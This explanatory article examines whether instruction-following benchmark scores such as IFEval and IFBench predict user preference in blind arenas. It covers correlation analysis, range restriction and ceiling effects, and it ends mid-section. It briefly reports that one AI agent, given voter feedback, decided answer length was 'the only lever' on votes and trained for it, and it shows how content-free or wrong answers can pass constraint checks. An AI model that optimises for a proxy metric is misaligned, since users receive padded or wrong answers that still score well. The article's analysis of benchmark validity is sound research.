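# Whether instruction-following benchmark scores predict real user experience with language models

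## What do instruction-following tests measure, and how is user experience measured?

An instruction-following benchmark tests how well a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, obeys the terms of a request. It consists of a fixed set of prompts, each with one or more constraints, such as a word limit or a required format. A model's compliance score is either the share of constraints its answers satisfy or the share of prompts for which its answer satisfies every constraint. User experience means how people judge and react to a model when they use it, and researchers gauge it from votes, ratings, behavior and surveys. Anyone who picks a chatbot by its compliance score assumes that a higher score predicts a better user experience.

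### Scoring an answer by program

One prompt in IFEval, the benchmark that set the pattern for this kind of test, asks how to get the GNSS timestamp (a time reading from navigation satellites) on an Android phone. The answer must explain the steps to teenagers, use at least four sentences and contain the letter n at least three times. A short program counts the sentences and the letter n, and the reply passes if it meets both minimums. The program doesn't check whether a teenager could follow the explanation or whether the steps work on a real phone, so wrong content doesn't lower the score.

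Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built IFEval from 541 prompts and 25 types of verifiable constraint, meaning ones that a short program can check. The types include word counts, required and forbidden keywords, a set number of bullet points, output in the data format JSON, and answers with no capital letters or no commas. They started with simple tasks such as "write an essay" and added one to three randomly chosen constraints to each. A language model then helped them remove illogical combinations and reword the remaining prompts, and they edited every prompt by hand. Without the rewording, a model might score well only because it could handle one particular phrasing.

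Even simple checks can misjudge an answer. If a prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, the raw text contains extra asterisks and an exact match fails, though any reader would accept the answer. Zhou and colleagues therefore score every answer twice, first as written and then with a looser check. The looser check tries eight versions of the answer, covering every combination of three edits: removing the asterisks, the first line, and the last line. The constraint passes if any version meets it. Dropping lines removes openers like "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass real failures, such as an answer that meets its word limit only without its first line, so they treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

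There is also a choice of what to count. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts on which the answer meets every constraint. Instruction-level accuracy is the share of individual constraints met. Combined with strict and loose checking, that makes four numbers for the same set of answers. Here is an invented test with four prompts and seven constraints:

| Prompt | Constraints | Met under strict checking | Met under loose checking |
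|---|---|---|---|
| Email that ends with a fixed phrase | 1 | 0 (the phrase is in bold) | 1 |
| Travel tip under 100 words, no commas | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Notice with three bullet points, all lower case, "river" twice | 3 | 2 ("river" appears once) | 2 |
| Riddle inside quotation marks | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under strict checking, the model passes two of four prompts (50%) and five of seven constraints (71%). Under loose checking, it passes three prompts (75%) and six constraints (86%). The gap between the lowest and highest of these four scores is smaller in published results, but still large for a weak model. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2 Small scored 43.1% at the prompt level under strict checking and 59.1% at the instruction level under loose checking, while GPT-4 scored 76.9% and 85.4% on the same measures. An "IFEval score" can therefore mislead by many points if the report doesn't specify which of the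 four it is.

Zhou and colleagues restricted their test to things a program can check, such as letter counts, because the alternatives at the time had problems. Human grading was slow and expensive, and a second group of graders might not reproduce the first group's results. Grading by another language model depended on how good that model was. Some instructions, such as "write with a funny tone", also have no clear standard. With a word count, anybody who runs the same program on the same answer gets the same result.

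Checking answers by program limits what a test can cover. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, complain that IFEval "shaped itself around the evaluation method" rather than the ability it is supposed to measure. That seems to describe its scope accurately, although Zhou and colleagues said openly that they chose constraints they thought were either easy to verify or common in real use. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, report that leading models now score near perfect on IFEval, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. Newer program-checked tests, such as IFBench with its 58 new constraint types, are harder but use the same method.

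### Judges and rubrics

A program cannot determine whether an answer keeps a warm tone or suits its audience, so researchers check such constraints with an LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. *FollowBench* (2023), an early benchmark that uses an LLM judge, covers five kinds of constraint (content, situation, style, format and example). It adds constraints to a starting instruction one at a time, up to five, to show when a model starts to fail. It also uses rules for some checks, so Zhou and Shbita (2026) class it as a hybrid in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*.

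Judges let a test cover more, but they also add noise. On ComplexBench, a benchmark with a similar hybrid design, Zhou and Shbita saw scores vary by up to 2% when the same judge regraded the same answers with different random seeds. Xu and colleagues found a larger effect when they had three different models grade identical answers. The choice of judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points, though the order of the models hardly changed. A score such as "78% compliant" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which judge gave it. The ranking of models usually stays the same when the judge changes, and the ranking is what matters for a comparison with users' preferences between models.

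In a benchmark with human-written rubrics, people write a list of criteria for each prompt, and the LLM judge only decides whether the answer meets each one. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 1,645 prompts with up to 20 criteria each, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Some prompts are single requests, while others require the model to follow instructions from earlier in the conversation or from a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot.

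Under that rule, a model that meets each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about 70% of prompts with seven criteria and 36% of prompts with twenty. He and colleagues also kept only prompts that a model had already failed, so the resulting percentages measure performance on hard cases, not the share of ordinary requests that go well.

Writing a good rubric takes care. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who is reading an economics article in Spanish, summarizes it fluently and asks for help improving their Spanish. A criterion based on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, which this user doesn't need. Their rubric writers therefore restate what the user wants, and why, before they write any criteria. To test each criterion, the writer grades a sample answer by hand and compares the judge's verdict. The writer then edits the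 answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation, so the writers had to specify that they meant repeated stressed consonants at the start of words.

A rubric score still does not measure user experience, because experts decide what a good answer must contain and the person who would use the answer never reacts to it.

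### Four kinds of evidence about users

The best-known evidence comes from blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before voting for one of the models, a tie or "both are bad". The site chooses the pair and reveals the names only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, a voter cannot go by a model's reputation. By 2025 the site had collected more than three million votes, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

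Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site asks users which of two answers they prefer, rather than for a mark out of ten, because this is easier than holding thousands of strangers to one grading scale. To check the votes, they had Berkeley graduate students judge a sample of the same pairs blind and look up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of that gap to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors.

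A vote shows which of two answers somebody liked better, but not why. Voters can mark both answers as bad, but a vote for one answer doesn't show whether it was any good. Voters also compare two answers, whereas people normally see one at a time. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose questions may differ from other people's.

Like and dislike buttons inside a chatbot avoid the artificial setting because people are reacting to answers about their own tasks. But hardly anyone clicks them. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found only 65 dislikes in 40,000 sampled conversations with a popular Chinese AI assistant, or 0.16%. They consider such clicks reliable, partly because users gain almost nothing by clicking, but that also makes clicks rare. People who click may differ from those who don't, and an unrated answer could have been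 excellent or useless.

Behavioral signals are far more common. In the same 40,000 conversations, Hong and colleagues flagged 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones, together more than 200 for every dislike. They also counted 199 complaints, 187 dismissals and 756 "skims", where the next message arrives within 30 seconds and too soon for the length of the answer. To find these signals, they studied what users did around the time they clicked dislike, turned the patterns into simple rules and had a language model verify the matches. The signals require no extra effort from users, but they need interpretation. Someone who shares an answer may be pleased with it or mocking it, and someone who rewords a question may have disliked the reply or realized that the question was unclear.

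Surveys measure user experience by having people report it directly. The User Experience Questionnaire, a standard survey, covers how clear, efficient, dependable, stimulating and attractive a product is, according to a different *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark for critiques of user interfaces. Of the four kinds of evidence, only surveys can routinely cover trust or a whole month of use. But they depend on memory and willing participants, which makes them hard to run at scale, and Hong and colleagues object that an experience that changes from turn to turn is hard to capture with such questionnaires.

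### From votes to ratings

Votes between pairs do not yet make a ranking, because no visitor compares every model with every other. Chatbot Arena fills the gap with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The method gives each model a single number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,b-a}}$$

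Equal strengths give 50%, and the chance rises toward 100% as A's strength increases relative to B's. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. The site shows some pairs more often than others, so the calculation gives extra weight to votes on the rarer pairs. Only differences between strengths matter, so one model's strength can be set to zero as the reference point.

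The method can rank models that voters never compared directly. Suppose A beats B in three votes out of four, and B beats C in three out of four. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, and under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 9 to 1, or in 90% of votes. The resulting human preference rating places all the models on one scale.

A single rating per model also obscures differences between topics. In an early analysis, Chiang and colleagues sorted visitors' prompts by topic, drew 30 from each of several topics, and had an LLM judge compare GPT-4 with Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on movie recommendations. A single rating combines such results according to how often visitors ask about each topic. Someone who mostly asks for movie recommendations would hardly notice the difference between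 two models that the leaderboard places far apart.

### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually compare models' compliance scores with their preference ratings using rank correlation, or Spearman's rho. It runs from -1, when one ranking is the exact reverse of the other, to 1, when the two match. Zero means that neither ranking helps predict the other. The five models below come from a larger comparison in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025). The models' Chatbot Arena positions date from April 2025 and include style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting.

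| Model | Arena position | IFEval score | Order by Arena | Order by IFEval | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 91.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 87.2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 92.2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 92 | 61.8 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 103 | 79.6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two places, the formula is

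$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6$$

These five models only illustrate the arithmetic. With so few models, swapping two in a ranking can change rho a lot. For example, rho would rise to 0.7 if Qwen 1.5 72B and Llama 3.1 8B traded places in the IFEval order.

Rho also doesn't account for the size of the gaps between scores. Llama 3.3 70B leads Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.7 points on IFEval, and Llama 3.1 8B leads Qwen 1.5 72B by nearly 18, but each lead counts as one place. This is harmless when the models range from weak to strong, but it is a problem among leading models that all score close to the maximum, where a handful of prompts can decide which one ranks first. Rho therefore depends on which models are included, and it can be high across a wide range of models even when the ordering at the top is useless.

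### Three meanings of "predicts"

People who claim that a benchmark predicts user experience may mean that it ranks models in the same order as users do. That may be all a buyer choosing among ten models needs. Rank correlation measures this agreement. Liu and colleagues, for example, judge automatic benchmarks by how closely their rankings match Chatbot Arena's. They use Chatbot Arena as the reference because they have nothing better, and they acknowledge that it may be biased.

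A developer usually needs a stronger claim, that raising the score will improve the product. Suppose a company retrains its chatbot and its IFEval result climbs from 80% to 90%. A high rank correlation does not settle whether users will be happier. More capable models may comply better and also reason better, know more and write better, so compliance and popularity would rise together even if users cared little about compliance. Training aimed at the constraints alone could then raise the score without improving those other abilities. Hong and colleagues raise a related doubt about benchmarks in general, that people who mostly look things up and chat may barely notice the gains. To settle the question, an experiment would need to change a model's compliance, hold its other abilities as steady as possible and record how users respond.

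The most demanding claim is that a benchmark score predicts how one person will react to one answer. Hong and colleagues test this kind of prediction directly by giving a language model a conversation and an answer and asking it to predict whether the user reacted well or badly. A benchmark score alone cannot predict individual reactions, because it is one number for the whole model and stays the same for every answer and every reader. A model that wins 60% of its votes still loses the other 40%, and a ranking averages out those disagreements. *UXBench Pro* (2026), which evaluates experience with the individual user in mind, starts from the observation that different people may perceive the same response differently. For example, a 200-word explanation of the satellite timestamp that is correct and within every stated limit may be too long for an engineer who wanted one line of code and too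 short for the teenager in the prompt.

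## Do higher scores go with models that people prefer?

Across a wide range of models, higher scores do go with models that people prefer. Liu and colleagues compared several automatic benchmarks' rankings of 23 models, from Google's small Gemma 2 2B up to Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the style-controlled Chatbot Arena ranking of April 2025. IFEval mostly counts words, commas and bullet points, yet its ranking correlated strongly with the Arena ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.919 under loose checking and 0.880 under strict checking.

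IFEval also compared well with benchmarks that imitate human preferences. Arena-Hard, which reached 0.905, has 500 difficult prompts, and an LLM judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval, which works the same way with 805 prompts that are more open-ended, reached 0.761. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with simpler instructions, the figure was 0.911. With 23 models, the differences between IFEval's 0.919 and the two closest figures, 0.911 and 0.905, are not meaningful. But IFEval matched the best of these benchmarks without a judge, which costs about $20 in fees for each model tested on Arena-Hard.

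Style control doesn't explain the result either. IFEval scored 0.893 under loose checking and 0.895 under strict checking against the ordinary Arena ranking, which doesn't adjust for response length or formatting.

Ranking these 23 models by IFEval score therefore gives roughly the same order as voters' preferences. But few people choose from such a wide range of models. Someone deciding between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is probably not also considering Gemma 2 2B.

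### The ten models that voters ranked highest

Liu and colleagues publish every model's scores but don't report a separate correlation for the leading models. Using their scores, we calculated a correlation of 0.41 for the ten models that voters ranked highest, giving tied models the average of their ranks.

| Model | Arena position | IFEval score | Order by Arena | Order by IFEval | Difference squared |
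|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 91.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 90.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 17 | 87.8 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 87.2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 22 | 89.3 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37 | 92.2 | 6.5 | 1 | 30.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37 | 84.3 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 38 | 83.8 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
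| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41 | 89.3 | 9 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51 | 87.3 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 97, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 97}{10 \times 99} = 0.41$$

The same calculation on all 23 models gives 0.90, between the two published figures, so the method reproduces the original result. The drop comes from including only the models at the top of the list. Llama 3.3 70B had the best IFEval score but tied for sixth in the voters' ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth with voters and eighth on IFEval.

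Ten models are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% interval around the correlation of 0.41 runs from about -0.3 to 0.8, and leaving out Llama 3.3 70B would raise the correlation to 0.56. IFEval may still have some value at the top of the ranking, but a buyer comparing leading models can't assume that the 0.92 correlation holds among them.

The other benchmarks in the comparison have the same problem. The table below adds two more. MixEval uses questions with known answers, chosen to resemble what real users ask. Liu and colleagues' AlignEval tests how well a model judges other models' answers.

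| Benchmark | All 23 models (published) | Top ten (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 loose, 0.880 strict | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.911 | 0.55 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.34 |
| AlignEval, with Claude's verdicts as the key | 0.885 | 0.48 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.49 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.761 | 0.31 |

The lowest figure for the top ten models is 0.03, for a version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for style. IFEval ranks fourth among the ten measures Liu and colleagues list, although its figure drops more than most when the comparison narrows from all 23 models to the top ten.

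### Range restriction

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. A correlation shrinks when the cases being compared are all similar. Height helps a great deal in basketball, but it hardly helps predict how many points a professional player scores, because nearly all professionals are tall. The other influences on scoring are as large as ever, so the smaller differences in height explain less of the difference in points.

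A textbook formula gives the size of the effect. Let *r* be the correlation in the full group, and *u* the spread of the selected group as a fraction of the full group's spread. The correlation to expect in the selected group is

$$r' = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

The Arena positions of the top ten models are about 40% as spread out as those of all 23 (a standard deviation of 14 places against 34). With *r* = 0.90 and *u* = 0.40, the formula gives a correlation of 0.64 for the top ten. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter, so it is only a rough guide for rankings, but it suggests that range restriction accounts for about half of the fall from 0.90 to 0.41. Chance could easily account for the rest.

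The lower end of the list supports this reading. By our calculation, the IFEval scores of the other 13 models have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the Arena. Those scores span 31 points, from 56.5 to 87.9, compared with 8.4 points for the top ten.

Liu and colleagues also found that every benchmark of this type matched the Arena less well in their comparison than its creators had reported at its release. They suspect this is because their comparison included stronger models.

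Even two tests of instruction following can rank the best models differently. *IFMTBench* (2026) tests whether models obey instructions while translating, such as to use a given glossary or leave code unchanged. Across 15 models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.92 with IFEval's. Among its eight best models, the correlation was only 0.65, which could be chance with so few models. *IFMTBench* attributes the higher correlation mainly to model size, because the smallest models come last on every test and the largest come first. Gemma 4 31B was the best openly available model on IFEval but only the fourth best at following translation instructions. If IFEval can't reliably predict how strong models rank on another test of the same skill, there is little reason to expect it to predict how they rank in popularity.

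### Scores near the maximum

A test can also become too easy to show which models are better. *IFMTBench* reports strict, prompt-level IFEval scores of 96.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 93.2% for Gemma 4 31B. Of the 541 prompts, Gemini failed about 20 and Gemma about 37. Even a much better model could score at most 3.7 points higher than Gemini. With 541 prompts, the margin of error near Gemini's score is about 1.6 points either way, so scores of 96% and 97% are effectively tied.

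This ceiling effect and range restriction both lower the correlation, but they are different problems. No test will separate leading models well if they really are similar, whereas a harder test will reveal differences that a too-easy test missed. On IFBench, the newer program-checked test, the same two models scored 71.3% and 48.7%, a gap of nearly 23 points, compared with 3 on IFEval.

Whether a benchmark has reached its ceiling also depends on which models are tested. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) drops a benchmark if the best model leads the median model by less than 5% of the scale. IFEval easily passes that rule among the 15 models above, where the best score is 96.3 and the median is 85.8. But those 15 include a model with 0.8 billion parameters, which scored 55. IFEval is still useful to a developer comparing small models that run on a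 phone, but it has little room left to separate the newest models from the largest companies.

The top ten models in the April 2025 comparison scored between 84 and 92, so the ceiling of 100 was not the main problem. It would probably matter more in a repeat with today's leading models, because their scores are closer to 100 while voters can still prefer one to another.

### General ability as a common cause

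A high correlation also doesn't prove that voters care about how well a model follows instructions, because general ability can raise both compliance and popularity.

An early comparison of benchmarks with human judgments shows how strong this common factor can look. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) tested four of Meta's Llama 2 chat models from 2023, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. They ran the models on 160 benchmarks and benchmark subsets, mostly tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They also paid 2,104 people to compare the models' replies with those of GPT-3.5 in more than 11,000 single exchanges and 2,000 longer conversations. At least three people rated each pair on a scale from 1 to 7.

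Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the human ratings. The benchmarks tested didn't include IFEval, but one was similar: it requires a model to follow an instruction that goes against what it would normally do. That task had the second-highest average correlation with the ratings. However, ratings for help with language, such as making a sentence friendlier, had no correlation with most benchmarks, and ratings on safety prompts had a negative one.

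Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dominant "general ability" factor behind these results, which is plausible, but four models can't establish it. The models come from one family and differ mainly in size, so any two measures that improve steadily with size will rank them identically. Two unrelated rankings of four models also have a 1 in 24 chance of being identical. The analysis found three underlying dimensions in the correlations, but three is the most that four models can produce, whatever the tests measure. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading too much into such a small sample. The study's lasting value is its design, which used many raters, a wide range of everyday requests and the same models on both sides of the comparison.

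Desai and colleagues provide better evidence for a common factor. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labeled each benchmark by what it claims to measure, and checked whether benchmarks with the same label agree more than benchmarks with different labels. Capability benchmarks often didn't, and rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as well as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests. A single ability score per model also predicted which reasoning and knowledge questions the model would get right about as well as two separate scores did. This is only indirect evidence about IFEval, because their capability labels don't include instruction following.

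There are hints that IFEval behaves similarly. In *Benchmark^2* (2026), a comparison of benchmarks, IFEval ranked models much as EQ-Bench did. Kendall's tau, another measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.80, which without ties means that the two tests put 90% of all pairs of models in the same order. EQ-Bench tests how well a model understands emotions, which has little obvious connection with IFEval's checks, such as counting commas. *LiveBench* (2024), a broad test with objectively checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, had a correlation of 0.91 with Chatbot Arena scores, about the same as IFEval's. Quite different tests can apparently predict users' opinions of a model about equally well, at least when the models vary enough.

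The data from Liu and colleagues allow a rough check on how much of IFEval's success is general ability. MixEval, with its questions that have right answers, can stand in for knowledge and reasoning. By our calculation, it has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the Arena ranking and also 0.81 with IFEval. A partial correlation estimates how strongly IFEval and the Arena would agree among models with equal MixEval results:

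$$\frac{0.90 - 0.81 \times 0.81}{\sqrt{(1-0.81^2)(1-0.81^2)}} = 0.71$$

Most of the relationship between IFEval scores and preference therefore remains among models with equal MixEval scores. If IFEval only measured indirectly what MixEval tests, the figure would be close to zero. The same calculation for MixEval, among models with equal IFEval scores, gives only about 0.33.

This is some evidence that IFEval scores track something voters like besides knowledge and reasoning, though it may not be compliance itself. MixEval measures ability imperfectly, so the 0.71 still reflects abilities it misses, such as writing skill. Careful work in the final stages of training may also produce a chatbot that obeys word limits and is pleasant to talk to, without either quality causing the other.

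### Ten chatbots from one base model

Comparing models that start out identical can reduce this problem. In the autumn of 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7 and Kimi K3, the same base model from NVIDIA, with about 30 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but not yet to answer requests. Each agent had six days to turn it into the best chatbot it could, with up to 1,000 hours of graphics processor time and $300 of credit for running the agent itself. Each chose its own training data and wrote its own code. The agents were told that the result would be tested on benchmarks and judged by people, but not which benchmarks would be used.

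All ten agents produced a working chatbot. The chatbots had the same size and early training, so any differences came from what the agents did. Huang and colleagues tested the chatbots on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and 4 for safety. To summarize capability, they took the 12 benchmarks on which NVIDIA's own finished chatbot clearly beat the base model, and measured how much of that gap each new chatbot closed. Each chatbot's overall progress, the median of its 12 figures, ranged from 32% for the one Step 5 Preview trained to 76% for the one GPT-6 Astra trained.

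To measure human preference, the researchers ran a blind arena modeled on Chatbot Arena, online and at a research conference on language models. Visitors cast 1,685 votes, of which 1,291 passed checks such as whether the voter had enough time to read both answers. The ratings use the 795 valid votes from conversations without web search. With style control, the Astra-trained chatbot scored 1,095 and NVIDIA's own scored 1,094, while the lowest of the ten scored 887. On this scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

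Rank correlations with these ratings varied enormously between measures:

| Measure | With ratings without style control | With style-controlled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Median answer length | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Overall benchmark progress | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| IFBench | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| MultiChallenge | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Huang and colleagues published both figures for answer length and overall progress, and the first figures for WildBench and Arena-Hard. We calculated the others from their tables. For the style-controlled ratings, the squared differences in rank add up to 102 for IFBench and 152 for MultiChallenge, an LLM-judged test of longer conversations. These sums give rank correlations of about 0.38 and 0.08. With ten models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and both are below that.

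Here, the two tests closest to instruction following matched voters' preferences less closely than a broad mixture of benchmarks did, and far less closely than WildBench, in which an LLM judge rates answers to real users' tasks. The chatbot that Step 5 Preview trained ranked third of the ten on IFBench but ninth with voters. Almost a quarter of its answers in the arena were shorter than 150 characters, and such short answers can satisfy a list of constraints but still disappoint the person who asked.

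But these low correlations are weaker evidence about instruction following than they seem, because neither test separated these chatbots well. On IFBench, the best and worst differed by 6.4 points, or about 19 of 300 prompts. On MultiChallenge, all ten scored between 13.0% and 17.0%, a difference of about 11 of 266 conversations. The base model, which can barely hold a conversation, scored 15.4%. This is a floor effect, the reverse of IFEval's ceiling effect. MultiChallenge was so hard for these chatbots that their order on it was mostly noise, so a correlation as low as 0.08 was almost inevitable, however much users care about the skills it tests.

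WildBench's 0.95 correlation also needs some caution. Visitors to the arena could pick a ready-made question instead of writing their own, and most of the ready-made questions came from WildChat, the same collection of real chatbot conversations that WildBench takes its prompts from. IFBench also takes its prompts from WildChat, though this didn't raise its correlation much. LLM judges also tend to share people's preference for long, formatted answers. When style control removes the effect of that preference from the ratings, the correlation falls to 0.88 for WildBench and 0.70 for Arena-Hard.

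The scoring method may itself matter. Desai and colleagues looked for what makes two benchmarks rank models alike and found that shared use of an LLM judge was a stronger predictor than a shared subject. A judge that rates whole answers works much more like an arena voter than a program that counts keywords does.

### Length and completeness

In the table, a chatbot's median answer length predicts its rating about as well as its progress on 12 capability benchmarks does. The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes overall. It won 57% when the two answers were nearly equal in length and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long as the other.

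In the style-controlled analysis, bulleted lists and bold text each had a larger estimated effect on votes than length did, though the estimates are imprecise. Controlling for style lowered the NVIDIA chatbot's rating by 88 points and the Astra-trained chatbot's by 66.

Longer answers from these chatbots tended to be more complete, and some of the chatbots hardly explained anything, so voters who preferred length did not necessarily like padding. The chatbot that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash trained came last. Its median answer was 61 tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and one in five of its answers had fewer than 150 characters. Many people who ask for advice or an explanation need more than that. A statistical adjustment for length can't separate useful detail from filler.

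Huang and colleagues think that benchmark scores and votes differ because they measure different things. Most benchmarks test one skill and require a fixed answer format. Voters judge a whole answer to their own question, and they preferred complete, detailed answers. For example, the chatbot that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for NVIDIA's chatbot with its reasoning mode off, but it ranked eighth of the ten with voters. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, which helps with competition problems. The arena hides that reasoning, so people often saw only a short reply. In 8.6% of cases, the reasoning used up the available space and the arena had to force a final answer.

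The same explanation could apply to IFBench. A program that checks for keywords gives no credit for extra detail, and a longer answer gives the model more chances to break a constraint.

### What happened when the chatbots improved

The second stage of the experiment comes closer to answering the developer's question of whether raising a score will make users happier. Each agent received the votes from between 213 and 276 conversations with its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. Huang and colleagues then repeated the benchmarks and opened a new arena. NVIDIA's chatbot took part in both arenas unchanged, so they could measure how much each of the others rose or fell relative to it.

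Eight of the ten chatbots narrowed the gap, with a median gain of 28 points across all ten. The median change in overall benchmark progress was only 2 points. The two changes were unrelated, with a rank correlation of -0.19. For IFBench alone, we calculated a correlation of -0.17.

The DeepSeek-trained chatbot gained the most with voters, 172 points, and its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. Its IFBench score rose by only 1.7 percentage points. The chatbot that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 points with voters, while its IFBench score fell from 25.0% to 16.3%. It also stopped ending its answers to a science test with the required "Answer:" line. Arena visitors, who typed their own questions, had no reason to want that line, but without it the chatbot lost nearly all its marks on the test.

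Longer answers don't explain every gain. The Step-trained chatbot improved by 98 points while its answers stayed almost the same length. The Astra-trained one cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's. According to Huang and colleagues, the agents also used the votes to find and fix problems such as incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals. One agent, however, decided that length was "the only lever" on votes and trained its chatbot accordingly.

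The correlation between overall progress and the ratings also fell in the second stage, from 0.72 to 0.30. This was probably in part because the ten ratings now spanned 132 points, down from 208.

The second stage shows that chatbots can become considerably more popular without scoring better on instruction following, and in the MiniMax case while scoring much worse. But none of these results prove that users are indifferent to better compliance. Most of the IFBench scores changed by only a few points, which is about what chance alone could produce on 300 prompts, and the difference between two uncertain ratings is more uncertain than either rating. The second arena also had different questions and voters, and no one tried to change compliance while keeping everything else the same.

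## Can a wrong answer pass an instruction-following test?

A wrong answer can get full marks. In one IFEval prompt, the model must give the height in feet of the world's tallest skyscraper in 2000. The answer must use the word "skyscraper" at least eight times and end with the exact phrase "Is there anything else I can help with?" A model could reply that the tallest skyscraper was 12 feet high, repeat "skyscraper" seven more times, add the closing phrase, and pass because it met both constraints. The correct answer "1,483 feet, the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur" would score zero because it meets neither.

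A metric is correctness-blind if the score stays the same when the content of an answer becomes wrong or useless. IFEval is correctness-blind, because changing 12 feet to 1,483 in the first answer doesn't affect the score. For each prompt, the checking program has only a list of constraints and their settings, such as a keyword and how often it must appear, with no correct answer to compare against. EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, shows sample records from IFEval and the newer IFBench, and the field for a reference answer is empty in both.

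### A program that always prints "AAA"

Zhou and Shbita, who work at IBM, scored a program that ignores the prompt and always outputs a fixed string such as "AAA", and it got 17.55 on IFEval. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model built to continue text rather than follow instructions, scores 19.72 on a public leaderboard.

The string "AAA" passes because many constraints are bans or upper limits. It contains no commas or forbidden words and is well under 300 words long. One prompt asks for a story from a man's perspective, with some conversation, that uses the letter i no more than twice. The program only counts the i's, so any single letter passes.

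This result mostly shows where the scale starts. Random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test scores about 25%, and an answer with no content scores about 18 on IFEval. GPT-2 beats the fixed string by only two points, so its score is little evidence that it can follow instructions. But no fixed string could get close to the 96.3% that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored, because some prompts require all capitals and others all lower case. A model with a high score must be responding to each prompt's constraints, but the score doesn't measure the quality of the rest of the answer. Zhou and Shbita don't specify which of IFEval's four scores they used.

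One remedy is to set a minimum standard for every answer. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered language models, describes an IFEval-style test that gives zero to any answer that is in the wrong language, incoherent or excessively repetitive, however many constraints it meets. This rule would catch "AAA" and probably the string of skyscrapers. It wouldn't catch a fluent paragraph that uses the word eight times and gives the height as 900 feet. Users are much more likely to encounter that kind of error, which is also much harder to notice.

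### Checklists can have the same gap

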